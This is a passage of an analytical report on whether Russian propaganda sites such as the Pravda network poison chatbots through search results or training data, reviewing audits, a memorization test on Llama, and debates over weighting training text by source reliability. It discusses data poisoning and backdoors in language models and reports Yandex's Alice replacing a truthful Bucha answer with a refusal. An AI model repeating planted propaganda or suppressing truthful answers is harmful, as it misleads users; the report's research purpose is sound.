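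NewsGuard's figures make it doubtful that the network caused most of the errors. In the *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the company tested 11 chatbots on false claims in the news, and they repeated 30.9% of them. The rate in the Pravda audit was close to this, at 33.55% of 450 answers, or 151. Only 56 answers in that audit linked to the network, and some of those rejected the claim. Two of the ten chatbots did not cite sources, which accounts for part of the difference.

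Alyukov and colleagues distinguish more clearly between repeating false claims and linking to the network. Gemini repeated false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but never linked to the network. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links but rarely endorsed a false claim. Across all chatbots, only four answers used a link to the network to support a falsehood. Ten others presented the network's stories as one side of "conflicting reports", which could make them seem more respectable than they are.

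### Questions with no good sources

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids, subjects on which reliable information is scarce, explain the links better than grooming does. None of the answers to their three general questions on widely reported subjects, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, linked to the network. All 34 links appeared in answers to five narrower questions. When asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia, Copilot cited the network all eight times.

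The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions, which seems too strong. Flooding the web with articles should have the most influence where few other pages compete with them, so links confined to obscure subjects are compatible with both explanations. They accept that a campaign could target data voids deliberately, but doubt that this one does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

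The researchers' 5% figure also depends on their mix of questions. There were only 13, so a different set could have changed it considerably. In their small additional tests, results varied even between models from the same company.

Newer audits confirm that obscure subjects are a weakness. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates the risk of disinformation on websites, built its questions from data voids, which are subjects without mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%, which works out to about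 a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's. Because GDI chose subjects without mainstream coverage, these are not the rates a typical user would see.

Mistral was also inconsistent. GDI asked it eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The answers ranged from saying there was no evidence for this to stating it as fact.

The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organization under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin and 52% rebutted them. Mistral said that it took disinformation extremely seriously and was improving its detection methods. OpenAI said that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of sources, cites them openly and filters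 harmful content. In the reported statements, neither company said what it removes from training data.

### Reading a page and training on it

None of these audits shows what the models learned in training, because a chatbot that searches the web can take a claim from the pages in its prompt. For example, NewsGuard asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. Developers normally need much longer than two weeks to train and release a model, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article by searching. NewsGuard writes that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but its test found links to only 92 of them.

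The distinction also determines what a developer can do. A search tool can stop returning a site immediately. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 out of 34 to 1. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. Other sites repeat a publisher's claims, so excluding the publisher does not exclude the claims.

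*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found the same limitation on a larger scale. Trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether each supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting results, since such material also appeared on mainstream sites. The best language model identified supporting results with an F1 score of 0.73, so checking the content helps but still leads to many errors.

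### What Common Crawl contains

The most direct investigation of training data is *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The researchers looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, then tested whether a large language model could reproduce some of it.

Common Crawl had archived only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site by November 2024, but roughly 40,000 by November 2025. The site publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easy for crawlers to find. The sitemap grew much faster than the number of archived pages, so Common Crawl had collected only part of the site.

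Each Common Crawl release contains roughly two billion items, so even 40,000 pages would make up only about 0.002% of one. DFRLab argues that this is still dangerous, citing the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can poison a large model. But those documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, not repeat a false claim.

DFRLab then tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it continued with the rest. The researchers chose a base model because post-training can hide what a model has memorized. This model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not measure how much Pravda material models have memorized.

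It tested other state-linked text instead:

- **An RT article.** This January 2023 story promoted the false claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times before the end of 2023, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word.
- **Reliable Russian News.** This site belongs to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them.
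- **Glassbridge.** This network of Chinese public relations firms distributes state media under other names. Most of its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archived copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text.
- **A Chinese press release.** Glassbridge sites also carry press releases as ordinary text. Llama reproduced one almost word for word, about a documentary by the state broadcaster CGTN.

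The evidence supports the claim that a major model trained on some state propaganda, which is narrower than DFRLab's conclusion that training data have "already been compromised". RT wrote its article for its many human readers, not for chatbots, and other sites may have copied it. The CGTN press release also went out through the distribution service PR Newswire. So the results don't show that publishing on sites built for crawlers gets propaganda into training data.

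The failure with Reliable Russian News is also hard to interpret. DFRLab takes it as evidence that archiving a page does not guarantee its entry into a model's training data, and Meta does filter and deduplicate its data. But Meta may have trained Llama on the pages without Llama memorizing them, since models cannot recite most of their training text. DFRLab does not report how many articles it tried from each source, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

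### Presence, memorization and belief

Claims about contaminated models often conflate three findings: that a text was available for training, that a model can recite it, and that the model has internalized it. The table shows the evidence for each.

| | Pravda network | Other state-linked text |
|---|---|---|
| In a public archive | Yes, about 40,000 English-language pages | Yes, including RT and Reliable Russian News |
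| In a model's training data | Likely for some newer models, but nobody has shown it | Yes for the RT article and the CGTN press release, judging by Llama's near-exact copies |
| Memorized | Not tested on a suitable model | Yes for those two texts, not shown for Reliable Russian News |
| Believed | Not tested | Not tested |

The last row matters most for source trust. Llama copied the RT article almost exactly, but this does not show how it would answer a question about laboratories in Ukraine that did not mention RT.

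Questioning finished chatbots would not settle this either, because post-training and other safeguards change their answers. Centrum.cz reports that researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi tested six chatbots on seven questions about Russian disinformation. Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian-language answers. It also generated a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre but replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it.

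The apparent political orientation of a model's training also does not predict its answers. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested open models adapted for different languages of the region. When tested in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. They conclude that the composition of the training text, the languages it covers and the format of the prompt matter more than a model's national origin.

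A proper test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the network's pages and one without. Researchers would turn off web search and ask both about the network's claims, obscure as well as famous. The obscure claims matter because other pages in a corpus contradict the story about Ukrainian laboratories but may never mention an invented incident in a small village. Deduplication would remove many of the network's duplicate pages, but its automatic translations might survive and could reinforce a claim as paraphrases do, though nobody appears to have tested this.

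The developers of TildeOpen removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their pretraining data. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, on the grounds that most of it comes from within Russia's legal environment. To their knowledge, no other developer had done this. Training a second copy on the unfiltered data would show whether the filter changed which claims the model treats as true.

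## Should training text be weighted by reliability, and who decides?

TildeOpen's developers removed sanctioned Russian sites before training, which is the most drastic way to deal with a distrusted source. A developer can also sample some sources more often than others, score individual documents and keep the best, label each document with its origin, or leave the text alone and rely on the model to infer which sources are accurate. Developers already favour some text over other text, but the reasons they give publicly are mostly about benchmark scores. Weighting text by reliability would require someone to decide which sources are reliable, and in the United States that question has come up in court cases and federal contracts.

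### How developers weight text now

Excluding a source and sampling it more often are versions of the same operation. If L_s is the average loss on text from source s, and w_s is that source's share of the training examples, training works to reduce

Σ w_s L_s

A weight of zero excludes the source, and a larger weight gives it a larger part in every update.

GPT-3 is an early example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that OpenAI's researchers sampled more often from the datasets they considered higher in quality. They accepted a little overfitting in return, meaning the model would partly memorize text it saw repeatedly. The table shows three of the datasets.

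| Dataset | Passes through the data | Share of training examples | Size (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 |
| Filtered web pages from Common Crawl | 0.44 | 60% | 410 |

A Wikipedia passage therefore appeared nearly eight times as often as a typical web passage. Weights of this size still would not settle the dispute over velite, the invented mineral that one encyclopedia entry and fifty forum posts describe differently. The model would train on the entry 3.4 times and on the posts about 22 times in total, so the encyclopedia's share of the evidence would rise from 2% to about 13%. The repeats would also be identical copies, which changed GPT-3's behaviour much less than paraphrases did in Berglund and colleagues' tests.

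Later developers chose weights by testing them. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google model, reports weighting each source by how well it performed in a smaller model, with a limit to stop small sources such as Wikipedia from appearing too often. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a paper on DeepMind's Gopher, compares several mixtures of web pages, books and news. The best mixture depended on the test. More books helped the model on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, while more text from the web dataset C4 helped it predict other C4 text.

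*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly licensed text, gives unusually detailed weights. The researchers trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each source and scored each model on benchmark tasks. The amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality, so they repeated some sources and cut others.

| Source | Size (GB) | Times repeated |
|---|---|---|
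| Scientific preprints | 19.5 | 6 |
| Openly licensed web pages | 58.1 | 6 |
| News | 0.25 | 6 |
| Foodista, a recipe site | 0.08 | 6 |
| US court decisions | 77.5 | 1 |
| Books from before 1929 | 46.3 | 1 |
| Biodiversity Heritage Library | 35.5 | 0.25 |

The researchers call these weights heuristic. The weights clearly don't rank the sources by accuracy, since a recipe site has the same multiplier as scientific preprints and a natural history library has a much smaller one.

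The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, relies more on filtering. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), it trained OLMo 2 on the 10% of web pages that a classifier ranked highest in an already cleaned and deduplicated collection. It also added academic papers, mathematics, code and Wikipedia. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the successor model had a further training stage after pretraining, which used 100 billion "high-quality" tokens from a pool of about 2.2 trillion. The team chose them by testing which datasets improved particular capabilities. Other developers label where their training text came from, as was done for Step 3.5 Flash.

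### What a quality score measures

A quality classifier estimates how closely a page resembles text that its designers consider good. The GLaM team trained theirs to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites from other web pages. An older method relies on readers' votes instead. *The Pile* (2021) describes a dataset of web pages chosen by how many upvotes links to them received on Reddit, as a proxy for quality.

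Neither method checks whether claims are true. A page that says to bake cakes at 450°F would score about the same as one that says 350°F, because the vocabulary and sentence structure are the same. A correct answer full of spelling mistakes would score worse than either. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues tested the GPT-3 filter using articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter's scores did not line up with factual accuracy. It was also more likely to select newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

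Reliability scorers do exist, mostly as tools for readers. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to score web text from 0.1 to 1. They took their labels from three organizations that rate news outlets, converted each rating to the same scale, and combined them:

0.4 × Media Bias/Fact Check + 0.35 × Ad Fontes Media + 0.25 × NewsGuard

Every statement starts with its outlet's score, so a mistake in a highly rated newspaper is labeled reliable. Most of the labels were high, so Chandra and colleagues produced lower ones by damaging articles and multiplying the score by the share of information that survived. They put that share at 40% when they replaced words with their opposites, which reversed the statements, and at 62% when they cut words down to their stems. An article from an outlet rated 0.9 would thus score 0.36 after the first change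 and 0.56 after the second. They acknowledge that recoverable information isn't the same as reliability. Their model reproduces the labels well, with an average error of about 0.1, but that error measures agreement with the formula used to make the labels.

### What weighting could gain

The simplest argument for weighting is that a model cannot learn a falsehood it never trains on. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies also showed that training on less junk lets a model store more useful facts. But the measured gains in truthfulness are modest. In Gao and colleagues' tests, better-selected documents raised the TruthfulQA score only slightly, and those documents were selected for quality rather than for the accuracy of their sources. No published experiment appears to have weighted a pretraining corpus by the accuracy of its sources and then counted the false beliefs that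 resulted.

Weights learned from data have had some success in post-training, a later stage of training. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) tests them on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Adding about 110,000 synthetic examples to 45,000 from people gave worse results than the human examples alone, but with learned weights the mixture did better than either source by itself. Learned weights also improved models trained on human data mixed with noisy or adversarial data from bots. Results were measured by loss on a test set, so whoever picks the test set decides which data get more weight.

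Weighting could also protect against flooding. Suppose a developer allows each publisher at most 1,000 articles per training run. If a network published 40,000 articles, each would have a one in 40 chance of being included, and doubling its output would only halve that chance. GPT-3's weights did not limit individual sites within Common Crawl, so a site with more pages had more influence. A per-publisher limit fails if the developer doesn't recognize that many sites have the same owner. The Pravda network had at least 97 sites, which could contribute 97,000 articles if the developer counted them as separate publishers.

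This kind of limit is easier to defend than a reliability score because it requires the developer to identify who owns a site but not to judge whether its claims are true.

### What weighting could lose

A filter that selects text resembling Wikipedia and books will discard the work of people who don't write that way. Researchers have measured this effect in the school newspapers, and it is probably larger for languages with few formal publications. Filtering by topic, as TildeOpen's developers did with Russian-language text, could similarly remove the work of independent Russian journalists.

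The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a related wrong, testimonial injustice, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a black man who is telling the truth. Such prejudice wrongs the speaker and deprives the hearer of knowledge. Fricker does not count innocent errors as testimonial injustice, and a classifier has no prejudices of its own, so the term fits better when a developer knows that a filter disfavours certain groups for reasons unrelated to accuracy and keeps using it.

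Fricker's remedy is for hearers to raise their estimate of a speaker's credibility when they suspect prejudice has lowered it. A developer could do something equivalent by measuring which groups a filter rejects too often and giving their text more weight, or by training a separate classifier for each language. GLaM's training data included some lower-scoring pages to limit the effect of the classifier's systematic biases. Sources that nobody has rated are harder to handle. Giving them no weight would remove small communities from the corpus, but giving them normal weight would let a propagandist escape a low rating by opening a new site.

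Respected sources also share errors, and giving those sources extra weight would strengthen the errors. In the tag experiment, models already internalized wrong definitions from a mostly reliable source more than right definitions from an unreliable one. The errors would be in the corpus even without weighting, and a source with a better record will mislead less often on average. But weighting would do harm on questions where a minority of sources is right. Keeping dissenting sources at a low weight would preserve their claims, though a model might not learn them well enough to use them.

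Excluding bad sources could also leave a model unable to recognize a conspiracy theory or explain what is wrong with it. The usual reply is that a model can learn about false claims from fact-checks and encyclopedias, but the models that Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned on corrected falsehoods still often believed them. Labelling sources instead would keep the text and give the model a way to connect claims with where they came from, but nobody has shown that this reduces belief in falsehoods.

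A cleaner corpus might teach a model less about sources. The models in the tag experiment could learn to discount a tag only because its definitions contradicted other text. A model trained without any unreliable sources would have no practice at discounting them if it later trained on bad text. This is speculation, but an experiment that removed the unreliable tag from stage one could test it.

Reliability also varies by subject. A medical journal is a good source on vaccines but not an especially good one on computing, so a single weight would be too high for some of its text or too low for the rest. A developer could set a weight for each combination of source and subject, but 10,000 sources and 21 subjects would require 210,000 judgements. Chandra and colleagues collected articles on 21 subjects but gave each outlet one starting score.

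### Who could rate the sources

A developer choosing between sources is in much the same position as the novice in the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), who has to choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can consider each expert's arguments, whether other experts agree, how people who assess experts rate them, whether they have an interest in the answer, and how often they have been right before. Goldman thinks the track record may be the best evidence, since someone who can't follow the astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse takes place.

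Rating firms act as assessors of experts. NewsGuard, which conducted one of the audits of the Pravda network, rates news outlets and says that its criteria are transparent and apolitical. Researchers often use such ratings as a benchmark, with some caution. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that process images and text judge news brands, compares the models' judgments with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which it calls "itself contested and Anglophone-centric" and treats as one professional standard. A developer who filtered a multilingual corpus with ratings like these would have little information about most of the world's publishers.

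The US dispute over NewsGuard concerns advertising, because ad agencies used its ratings to decide where to place ads. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in November 2024, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission accused the company of belonging to a "censorship cartel". The same month, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, claimed that NewsGuard had led boycotts to censor conservative media. In May 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC demanded records covering the company's methods, communications and staff since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and then went to court.

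The FTC treats this as a competition issue. According to State AG Report, the FTC's complaint against three agencies alleges that they used trade associations to agree on a shared "Brand Safety Floor" that targeted misinformation, which cut the revenue of many conservative publishers. When the FTC announced a similar settlement with a fourth agency, Havas, it argued that common standards protected the agencies from having to compete. Havas was the last of the six largest agencies to come under such an order. The orders on the first three bar exclusion lists based on political viewpoint unless a client asks for one.

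NewsGuard (2026) argues in its complaint that the FTC's antitrust investigation is a pretext for punishing a news organization, in violation of the First Amendment. The FTC withdrew its demand for records in April 2026, saying its settlements had made the demand unnecessary. A judge then denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, though she left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed, and *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* (Perlman, 2026) reports that appeal judges questioned its lawyer about that harm on 6 October 2026. Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, won an injunction against a separate FTC investigation in August 2025, and an appeals court upheld it that October (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025).

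These orders bind advertising agencies, so they would not stop a developer from using NewsGuard's ratings to choose training text. But they show that relying on a single rating firm is politically risky. The FTC's complaint is that rivals agreed on a common standard, which is another reason for developers to make their own choices and publish them.

Wikipedia offers a more open process. Editors of the English edition keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have debated repeatedly. The list rates sources from generally reliable to deprecated and links to the discussions. In 2017, for example, the editors decided that the *Daily Mail* was generally unreliable. The list also rates some outlets differently for different subjects, which a single score can't do. But the editors built it to settle which sources an encyclopedia may cite. Many quality classifiers already treat Wikipedia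 as an example of good text, so using its list of sources would count one community's judgement twice.

### When a government sets the standard

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319, Federal Register, signed 23 July 2025) requires US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless a user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order does not mention how developers should weight training text.

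The order could still affect weighting. A developer who gave certain outlets less weight might have to show that the reason was accuracy, not politics. The order also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it treats as distorting, and academics publish a good deal on both. Giving academic papers extra weight might therefore meet the truth-seeking principle but count as an ideological choice under the neutrality principle. Vendors can satisfy that second principle by disclosing their judgements in documentation, so publishing source weights would probably help.

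The White House budget office (OMB) issued the implementing memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025. It requires agencies to ask vendors for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model or its data. Agencies may also ask what a developer did in pretraining that affects factual accuracy, and what it changed to comply with another government's rules. TildeOpen's exclusion of sites under EU sanctions could well be such a change. The memo tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

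The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, objected that the order lets an agency withhold contracts from companies whose models don't match its own definition of truth-seeking. It predicted that this would lead to censorship and less reliable AI. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology.

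Later contract rules have moved in different directions. Defense Department guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the principles (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, still required models to follow "unbiased AI principles" in its June 2026 draft (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). The clause it issued in late September mostly drops that phrase and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make models respond factually (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier critics were relieved but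 still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

### Judging sources by the corpus they fill

A developer could score each source by how well it agrees with the rest of the corpus, and so avoid having to rate firms and governments. The models in the tag experiment seem to do something close to this during training. But the sources being scored also supply the evidence used to score them.

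Suppose a corpus contains two groups of websites that contradict each other on every point but agree among themselves. Group A supplies 60% of the text and group B 40%. Each A site agrees with 60% of the corpus and each B site with 40%. If the developer multiplies each site's weight by its score, group A's share of the corpus becomes

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 69%

Repeating the scoring and reweighting raises group A's share to 84%, then 96%, then 99.8%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether any claim is true, so its share would grow the same way even if everything group A says were false.

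Real sources agree on most things, which slows the process. If the two groups disagreed on a tenth of their claims, the scores would be 0.96 and 0.94, and one round would raise group A's share from 60% to only 60.5%, but the shift would still favour whichever group had more text.

Removing copies helps, but it is not enough. Goldman argues that another person's agreement supports a claim only if that person would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Followers who repeat whatever a leader says add no support, however many there are. Websites that rewrite one agency's reports in their own words are followers, but a program that looks for duplicate text might count them as independent sources. Established newspapers can have the same problem when they all rely on one official statement.

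Breaking the circle requires evidence from outside the corpus. A developer could score sources on claims that can be checked independently, such as election results, river levels or the dates of eclipses, and use those scores to weight everything else the sources publish. This applies Goldman's track-record criterion. It assumes that sources that are accurate on checkable claims are also accurate on others, and a propaganda site could exploit this by reporting football results correctly. The data used for checking must also be independent of the corpus. A reference database compiled from Wikipedia would reintroduce the same sources.
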